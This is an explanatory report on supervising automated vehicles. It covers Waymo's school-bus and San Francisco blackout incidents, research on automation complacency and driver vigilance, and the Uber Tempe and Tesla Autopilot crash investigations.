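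Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed a formal recall in December. The updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

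Waymo declined, according to Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman counts two failed fixes. He estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which contradicts the company's claim. Neither figure is strong evidence, because Koopman calls his a back-of-the-envelope analysis and Waymo's comparison comes from the company under investigation. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, which shows that people break this law too, but rates can't be estimated from a single incident.

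The January case also shows a limit of the recall. The car stopped and then sent a question. Software that keeps a car waiting for a bus with active signals may not help if a person tells the car that the signals are off. It would also be wrong to apply the January explanation to the autumn incidents, because Waymo attributes those to the car's own decisions.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) notes that most of the incidents in the agency's earlier inquiry happened after the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta.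 Until NHTSA and the NTSB finish investigating, nobody outside Waymo can say how many of the later incidents involved a remote answer.

Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for part of that period, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody had to witness the violation.

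### The San Francisco blackout

Three weeks before the Austin case, Waymo's confirmation system had failed in a different way. The answers in San Francisco came too slowly.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a vehicle also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

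According to the January 2026 filing, vehicles detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its depots had lost power. Around 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or bringing them back.

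In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written a few days later, Waymo emphasised that its vehicles had "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that day. It did not at first disclose how many cars had stalled. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative cited trade secrets at a hearing in January, to some laughter from the audience. He acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

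Three weeks later, Waymo released the figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which covers vehicles that cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it. As far as Waymo knows, emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

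The 1,593 stops and the 7,000 crossings measure different things, so their ratio, roughly one in five, is not the share of junctions where something went wrong. Waymo says that the stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion or held up by erratic drivers, and that without a manual review it cannot always tell whether a car needed help. But a crossing can count as successful even if the car first blocked the junction for several minutes. Neither number shows how long cars waited for an answer.

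Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right but incomplete. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but that included waiting at junctions for a response from people who might be busy, so the software and management problems are hard to separate completely.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it awaits help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. On that view, Waymo's service worked as a Level 4 service partly because the cars got prompt answers at dark junctions. The German rule would require a vehicle in the same position to reach a minimal risk condition before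 sending its request.

Smith also speculates that the industry manages requests poorly when there are too few staff to answer them. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, the cars behind it can't move even if their requests are answered first. Handling each vehicle's request separately can therefore waste limited staff time and cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

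### How many questions 70 people can answer

Waymo has not published the length of its queue, but a rough calculation shows how easily one could form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each answer takes an agent 20 seconds, one agent can answer three requests a minute and all 70 can answer 210. A queue would form whenever the fleet sent requests faster than that.

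With all 3,000 vehicles on the road, the agents can keep up if each vehicle sends a request at most once every 14 minutes (3,000 ÷ 210 ≈ 14). If requests are more frequent, the queue grows.

That is probably ample on an ordinary day. Waymo's vehicles provide about 400,000 rides a week, or 40 a minute, so 210 answers a minute would allow about five questions per ride. The vehicles also resolve most of their questions themselves. Their difficulties in normal traffic are largely unrelated. For example, a car stuck behind a removal van in Phoenix doesn't make a car in Los Angeles more likely to need help.

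A blackout removes that independence, because hundreds of vehicles meet the same problem within the same hour. If all 829 vehicles were in the affected area at once and all 70 agents worked only for them, the agents could give each vehicle an answer about every four minutes. A taxi crossing a city grid can reach new traffic lights much more often than that.

If each vehicle needs an answer after every two minutes of driving, 415 requests a minute arrive at first, about twice what the agents can handle. The queue eventually levels off because a car waiting at one junction can't send a request about the next. By then, the vehicles spend so much time waiting that they send only 210 requests a minute between them. Each vehicle then takes 829 ÷ 210 ≈ 3.9 minutes to get from one answer to the next, with two minutes spent driving and almost two waiting.

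The wait depends heavily on how quickly the agents answer. If confusing scenes double the time per answer to 40 seconds, the delay triples. The agents can then clear only 105 requests a minute, and the full cycle lengthens to 7.9 minutes, of which nearly six are waiting.

These figures are illustrative. The 20 seconds is a guess, and the staffing numbers date from two months after the blackout. Real capacity is lower because the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, who deal with collisions and emergency services, and because each agent may answer only the types of question they are certified for. Cars that resolve their own questions reduce the demand. The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but a staff level that suits an average day could still be far too small for a citywide outage.

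A larger fleet would make the problem harder. An October 2026 Claims Journal headline referred to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 vehicles. Waymo would then need about 470 agents on duty to keep the same ratio of agents to vehicles, or each vehicle would have to request help much less often. Waymo expects requests to become less frequent, and its letter to the senator says that requests per mile have already fallen materially. A lower average would help on ordinary days, but the agents' workload in a blackout depends on how many vehicles send requests at once.

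### Waymo's remedies

After the blackout, Waymo mostly set out to reduce the number of requests its vehicles send to staff. It says staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles there more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It says a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an internal alert, so managers can step in sooner than they did on 20 December. Waymo also promised better emergency planning with the city and updated training for emergency services.

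The first measure in effect removes the need for approval at some junctions. In a marked area, a vehicle that would once have waited for a remote worker's approval can cross without it, and the worker's involvement becomes optional. This should prevent the traffic jams. Whether it makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often remote workers used to stop a vehicle from making a mistake, and Waymo does not give that number in its accounts of the blackout.

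The regional marking helps only with a problem that Waymo has anticipated. A flood, an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network could raise different questions. Smith observes that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote answers. Waymo says that its vehicles can continue safely to a suitable stopping place if they lose contact, but a few hundred vehicles looking for a place to stop in a gridlocked city would severely test that ability. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded more broadly that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

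### When approval helps

What approval does for safety depends on what the vehicle would have done without it.

When a vehicle would otherwise go ahead on its own, requiring approval lets a person stop its mistakes. For example, a driver who refuses a lane change because a motorcycle is approaching fast prevents a mistake that the system would have made if it initiated lane changes itself. Human error does limited damage here, because if the person approves carelessly, the vehicle does what it would have done anyway, and a needless refusal causes delay. The approval requests in San Francisco were largely of this kind, since the vehicles already had a rule for crossing intersections with dark traffic signals. Waiting for approval delayed the vehicles, however, and delay can be dangerous when a vehicle is in the path of a fire engine.

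If the vehicle would otherwise stay where it is, approval works as a release. It lets a shuttle pass a parked van and keeps a robotaxi from standing in the street for hours. But a careless answer can also cause a violation or a crash that would not have happened without the human. In Austin, the wrong answer led to a violation but not a crash. Release therefore needs stricter safeguards than filtering. The question should describe the manoeuvre, and the vehicle should stay where it is if the human says "no" or doesn't answer. For manoeuvres such as passing a school bus, a second person could check the answer before the vehicle moves.

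Neither kind of approval protects against a hazard that the system has missed, such as the stalled lorry in the earlier scenario. Between requests, a Level 2 driver has to watch the road for such hazards, while a driverless vehicle's onboard system has to operate without human help.

The most useful figures for judging approval would be the proportions of requests in which a person correctly refused a manoeuvre and wrongly approved one. If agents at dark junctions refused one crossing in twenty for good reason, Waymo gave up a valuable check when it cut the number of requests, but if they refused only one in ten thousand, the check mainly caused traffic jams. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and none would disclose even how often its vehicles ask for help.

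## Why attention fades when automation works

On most trips, a Level 2 driver who watches the road for hazards the system has missed will find none. Psychologists studied jobs like this long before cars could steer themselves, first with radar operators and later with pilots and industrial plant staff, and found that people tend to do them badly. The reasons matter because a driver who has stopped watching needs different help from one who is watching closely but expects the car to brake.

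### The job left over for the human

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still do whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

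Automation makes taking over harder. Physical skills decay without use, especially the timing and size of control movements, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators usually step in after something has gone wrong, when the situation calls for more skill than normal. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, and someone who has to act at once has no time to build one. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

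She was just as pessimistic about monitoring. Citing laboratory research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

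Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tyre slowly loses air and the car starts pulling to the right, a driver who is steering feels the pull. Lane centring cancels the pull, so a driver with their hands off the wheel may feel nothing until the system reaches its limit.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, since its operators get the least practice. She also thought that a process that can fail within seconds, without warning, needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Drivers often get some warning, for instance from brake lights ahead, so motorway driving doesn't quite fit her description. But in the stalled lorry scenario, a driver who waited to see whether the car would brake had only about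 three seconds left.

Her half-hour limit oversimplifies how attention declines, though. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of vigilance research on partly automated cars, reports that performance drops mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. After an hour, a person watching still detects some rare events, but fewer than at the start.

### Complacency, vigilance, underload and overtrust

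People often use "complacency" for every kind of driver inattention, so the word covers four different problems. A driver can have one without the others.

| Problem | What happens | When it appears | Example on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The person monitors the system less than necessary | After a spell of consistent performance | The driver answers messages because the car has kept its lane all week |
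| Loss of vigilance | The person gets worse at detecting rare events, even while trying | Mostly within the first 15 minutes of watching | The driver is still looking ahead but is slow to notice debris |
| Mental underload | The task demands so little that the person brings less attention to it | Possibly within five minutes | The driver starts to daydream soon after switching the system on |
| Overtrust | The person believes the system can do more than it can | Possibly before the first trip | The driver sees a stationary lorry and waits for the car to brake |

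People who trust a system more tend to check it less, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes complacency from overtrust because other tasks can draw a person away from monitoring even when trust is low. For example, a pilot who distrusts an instrument may still neglect it while dealing with a radio call.

Merritt and colleagues also describe a problem with how complacency is defined. Some researchers infer it only when a person has missed a failure, which is circular if they then use complacency to explain the miss. Others compare how often the person checks the system with how often they should, which avoids the circularity but requires someone to decide how much checking is right. If a system almost never fails and the person has other work to do, checking it less may be rational. Watching takes a driver constant effort and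 very rarely helps, but people in other cars also bear the risk when the driver stops watching.

Researchers disagree about how underload relates to vigilance. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) treats them as separate, describing long periods of keeping watch as demanding and stressful, and underload as the result of having too little to do. McWilliams and Ward treat underload as a cause of vigilance loss, either through a kind of fatigue that sets in when people do very little or through mind-wandering. A break every half hour might help a driver whose vigilance declines slowly, but it would do little for one whose attention shrinks within five minutes of handing over the steering.

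### The 1993 reliability experiment

The best-known study of complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested whether people monitor a system less closely when its reliability never changes. Across two experiments, 40 people used a personal computer that simulated some cockpit tasks.

An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first of those experiments. Each of the 24 participants did two tasks by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. An automatic system did a third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range. The researchers told participants that this system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

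Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. Normally a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press the correct key. Each participant completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5 percent) or 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

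In the first block, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, people with variable automation detected significantly more of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a breakdown. The constant group then improved but never caught up. Both groups had done about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, so ability did not explain the difference.

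Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation missed two. This suggests that automation can make people complacent without being very reliable, as long as its reliability stays constant. But the researchers had split only 24 people into four groups, which could easily have hidden a real difference. Merritt and colleagues cite later work in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though fewer than when they did the task by hand.

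In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later research and likewise concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

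Level 2 drivers officially have nothing to do except monitor, but in practice many also have a phone competing for their attention. Removing the phone might solve the complacency problem without solving the vigilance problem. In the experiment, even the better automation missed a malfunction every five minutes on average. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partly automated vehicle on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two and a half to four hours at 100 km/h.

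### Where drivers' attention goes

Drivers look away from the road more when a system steers for them. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time in manual driving and 64 percent with partial automation. The time spent looking elsewhere rose by half, from 24 to 36 percent. The paper also cites two other research teams that found changes in the same direction.

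Jalal Eddine and colleagues wanted to know whether drivers were only scanning their surroundings more widely or were also taking in things unrelated to driving. They put 27 volunteers, with an average age of 26, in a simulator for two drives of about ten minutes each, one manual and one partly automated. Each drive passed ten billboards showing well-known company logos. Afterwards, the researchers gave the volunteers a surprise memory test, showing them 35 logos and asking which ones they had seen during the drives.

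With automation on, the volunteers were more likely to look at the billboards and more likely to recognise them later. Towards the end of the automated drive, they looked at the billboards less but remembered them no worse. The researchers concluded that drivers had moved some of their attention from the task to the scenery. That is a reasonable reading, but the road was straight and the driver's lane was clear, so looking at a billboard had no consequences. The study did not test whether the drivers would have looked back at the road in time to respond to a hazard.

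Solís-Marcos and colleagues measured attention more directly, with electrodes on the scalp. Twenty young adults drove a simulator in six stretches of five to six minutes, three manual and three partly automated, at various speeds. A tone sounded every second. One in five was higher than the rest, and the drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they heard it. About 250 to 400 milliseconds after a high tone, the brain produces an electrical response called the P3, and researchers use its size to estimate how attentive a person is.

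The P3 was smaller during automated driving, and the drivers also rated that driving as less mentally demanding. If people had a fixed supply of attention, easier driving should have left more of it for the tones, and the P3 should have grown. One explanation is that the supply shrinks when a task demands little. The P3 also declined as the session went on, which looks like ordinary fatigue. The researchers could separate the two effects because they kept each stretch short and varied the order.

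The findings of these two experiments partly conflict. One suggests that automation leaves drivers with less attention overall, while the other suggests that it leaves them some to spare for billboards. Both could be true if underloaded drivers make less effort but are easier to distract, though nobody has shown both effects in the same drivers. Neither experiment included an emergency, so any link between crashes and a smaller P3 or a well-remembered logo remains a guess.

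The research base has a broader weakness. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, 18 used simulators, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. To isolate underload, they reasonably excluded studies in which drivers could do other things, so the review covers only drivers who follow the manual.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A troubling experiment on supervision involved people who were looking in the right direction. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and steered, braked and accelerated by itself, very reliably. The researchers told them to supervise the car at all times.

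After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a full rubbish bag. For 76 of the drivers, the XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of those drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

The event was sudden, but a driver could still avoid a crash. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail and found that the obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. At 70 km/h, hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 27 metres, which left 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to start braking. A driver could also steer around the obstacle.

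The drivers had plenty of instruction. Sixteen received written information that stressed their duty to intervene, and the other 60 had classroom training on the system's limits, including objects in the lane. All got reminders if they looked away too long or too often, and the reminders did bring their eyes back to the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the rest and reacted no sooner.

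The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 percent of them said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. Some hit the obstacle without putting their hands on the wheel. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the system's ability to handle the situation.

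These trust ratings need some caution because the drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just driven into a balloon car has a good reason to say they trusted the system. The setting may also have encouraged trust, since the drivers were Volvo employees in a Volvo, with a backup safety driver on board who presumably would keep them from harm. Nobody drove the same course manually, so the study can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. But reaction time alone doesn't explain why some drivers watched the obstacle approach and did nothing.

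Earlier inattention still mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of drivers' behaviour in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Of those who crashed, 70 percent had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who were slow to respond to the reminders were also at greater risk, as were those whose gaze stayed unusually fixed on the centre of the road. A driver who stares straight ahead looks attentive but may have stopped thinking about the traffic.

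### Why looking is not enough

In manual driving, a person who sees an object in the lane knows that nobody else will brake. With automation, the driver has to judge whether the car will brake and, as in the lorry scenario, can't tell from its behaviour until braking should already have begun.

Long experience makes this judgement harder. After the car has braked correctly behind hundreds of slowing vehicles, the driver reasonably expects it to brake again. A reminder to look ahead does not correct this expectation, because the driver can hold it while paying full attention to the road. Merritt and colleagues describe a similar laboratory result. Researchers tried to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures that were right in front of them.

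Steering may also help drivers understand what they see. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look farther ahead along the road when the car steers itself, and follow each point on it for a shorter time. It suggests that a person who is steering can predict the car's path from their own movements, while a passive driver lacks that signal and may look farther ahead to make up for it. If this hypothesis is right, a watching driver has to work harder than a steering driver to know where the car is going.

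*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared manual driving with hands-off Level 2 driving in a simulator, by day and after dark. Some of the hazards, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, developed into conflicts and others did not. When they did, drivers using Level 2 took their first relevant action later than manual drivers and with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to.

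Automation significantly affected when drivers first looked at the hazard in only one case, which the researchers suspect was a fluke. So the Level 2 drivers seem to have looked at about the same time as the other drivers but acted later. In terms of the four conditions for useful oversight, they had the information and were paying attention to it, but used up their time before deciding to intervene.

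### Drivers who stay alert

Some evidence is more encouraging. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, surveyed people who used such cars and kept 1,137 responses. Of those who answered the question, 88 percent agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time. Only 1 percent said they rarely watched the road.

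Respondents may have overstated their diligence, and many were Toyota staff or members of Tesla owners' groups. They also admitted to texting, eating and looking at the landscape more than in manual driving, and 1 percent said they slept while the system was driving. Unsafe behaviour was rare in the sample, as the researchers say, but the same rate of sleeping would be a serious problem in a fleet of a million cars.

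Other studies give mixed results. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which automation sometimes raised and sometimes lowered drivers' situation awareness. It also cites a study of Tesla's Autopilot that found a higher objective workload, the opposite of underload, particularly in complex traffic. An attentive driver on a busy street has to monitor both the traffic and the automation.

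Researchers interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in early 2022. All of them used Autopilot, a Level 2 system mainly for motorways, and 82 percent also had FSD Beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that also drove in cities. Many said they had grown complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander, some fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checked for hands. The researchers counted 22 people who relied too much on Autopilot and recorded no such case for FSD Beta.

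Twenty-five drivers reported a higher workload with FSD Beta, and 19 reported more stress, because they had to be ready for the car to do something dangerous at any moment. Tesla warned them in its instructions that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The system's erratic behavior seems to have kept drivers alert, much as variable reliability kept people alert in a 1993 study.

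The comparison is suggestive at best. The drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and FSD Beta for only eight, so they may not have had time to grow complacent with the newer system. City streets also require more attention than motorways, whether the driver or the car is in control. If FSD Beta kept people alert because it was unreliable, the effect should fade as Tesla makes the system more reliable.

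Forty-seven interviewees, however, said that Autopilot made them more aware of the vehicle and its surroundings, since they no longer had to concentrate on steering. This is hard to reconcile with complacency, unless the two accounts describe different moments or different people. The greater awareness they reported could also reflect the effect that Jalal Eddine and colleagues found. A driver who takes in more of the surroundings may feel more aware while paying less attention to the lane ahead.

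Helping drivers predict when the system will fail seems more promising than having it fail often. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise the situations in which a simulated failure was predictable, then recorded their gaze for the 30 seconds before each failure. As a predictable failure approached, they changed how they monitored, and they put their hands on the wheel and took control sooner than in failures they could not foresee. People can evidently save their attention for when it is needed if they know when that will be. The classroom training in the Volvo experiment taught drivers that the system might fail to handle an object in the lane, but not when one would appear.

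### When better automation makes things worse

If a carmaker improves a Level 2 system so that it fails a tenth as often, drivers get less practice and more reason to relax, so they miss a larger share of the remaining failures. The improvement helps only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed failures rises.

If the system fails once every $d$ kilometres and the driver misses a share $m$ of the failures, the average distance between failures that nobody handles is

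$$D = \frac{d}{m}$$

The figures below are illustrative. They do not come from any real car.

| System | Distance between failures | Share the driver misses | Distance between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 km | 5% | 20,000 km |
| Improved, driver somewhat less attentive | 10,000 km | 25% | 40,000 km |
| Improved, driver much less attentive | 10,000 km | 50% | 20,000 km |
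| Far better, driver never intervenes | 100,000 km | 100% | 100,000 km |

The improved system fails one-tenth as often, so the driver can miss five times the share of failures and the number of unhandled failures still halves. If the share missed rises tenfold, to 50 percent, the gain is gone, and above that the improved car is more dangerous than the original.

The last row shows that the danger has a limit, because a driver can't miss more than 100 percent of failures. The original driver missed 5 percent, so an improvement of more than twentyfold leaves fewer unhandled failures even if the new driver is asleep. The risk lies in smaller improvements, where the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough that the driver has to be ready to step in.

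The share of failures that drivers miss might rise as the system improves, because failures become rarer. Someone who covers 15,000 km a year with the original system on encounters 15 failures in that time, more than one a month. With the improved system, the same driver encounters three in two years and may barely remember the last one when the next occurs.

The formula treats all failures alike, which makes the improved car look better than it is. Engineers can most easily fix the failures they understand, such as trouble with faded lane markings at a known junction, and drivers can learn to anticipate those same failures. The remaining failures may be odder and harder to foresee, and DeGuzman's participants were slower to take over in unforeseen failures. The formula also counts a driver who brakes too late to avoid a crash as either a success or a miss, although the outcome is somewhere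 in between.

A carmaker can't tell from the system's reliability alone which row its cars belong in. It would have to measure how often drivers miss failures, which is slow when failures are rare. At one failure per 10,000 km, observing 100 failures takes a million kilometres of supervised driving.

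## Supervision on the road: crashes and driver monitoring

After a crash, investigators can often reconstruct what the driver was doing as the hazard approached, because some cars record speed, braking and even the driver's gaze several times a second. Crash investigations can't show how often drivers miss failures, though, because nobody investigates the failures that drivers catch. Some of the best-documented crashes involve an Uber test car, Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise.

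### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's automated driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had equipped the car with an experimental system that it was developing towards Level 4, but during tests a paid operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. Her instructions were to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and step in if the car got into trouble.

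The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
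| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |
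| 0 | Impact at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported seeing people cross mid-block.

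Uber designed the system to wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash by the end of the second, the system didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

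When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. The real reduction would have been smaller, because braking force takes time to build up.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 seconds without a break when she passed the crash site earlier that evening. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash.

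The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. Uber also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

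The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but the operator also chose to stream a show, and closer monitoring could have exposed this within days. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on as well.

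### Tesla Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Uber's operator was a trained employee whose only job was to supervise the car. Tesla gave a similar task to ordinary drivers with Autopilot.

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. When the agency stepped up the investigation in June 2022, it covered 830,000 vehicles and 16 such crashes (Fortune, 2022). The agency closed it in April 2024 (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2024).

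By then investigators had examined 956 crashes and found patterns in 467 of them. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives the breakdown:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, by accident.
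- In 145, the car left the road because of poor grip.

The frontal crashes are the clearest failures of supervision. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to respond but did not brake or steer in time. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds. These drivers had enough time and working controls, so they must have been inattentive or expecting the car to act.

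The 111 accidental disengagements are a separate problem. A driver who cancels Autosteer by nudging the wheel too hard, without noticing, believes the car is steering when neither of them is. Trusting the system more makes this mistake more dangerous, but even a fairly attentive driver can make it.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with a permissive system, creating a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These figures show how supervision failed, but they are not crash rates and don't include the trips on which drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes.

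In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla's filing conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, included more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks when drivers use it away from motorways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

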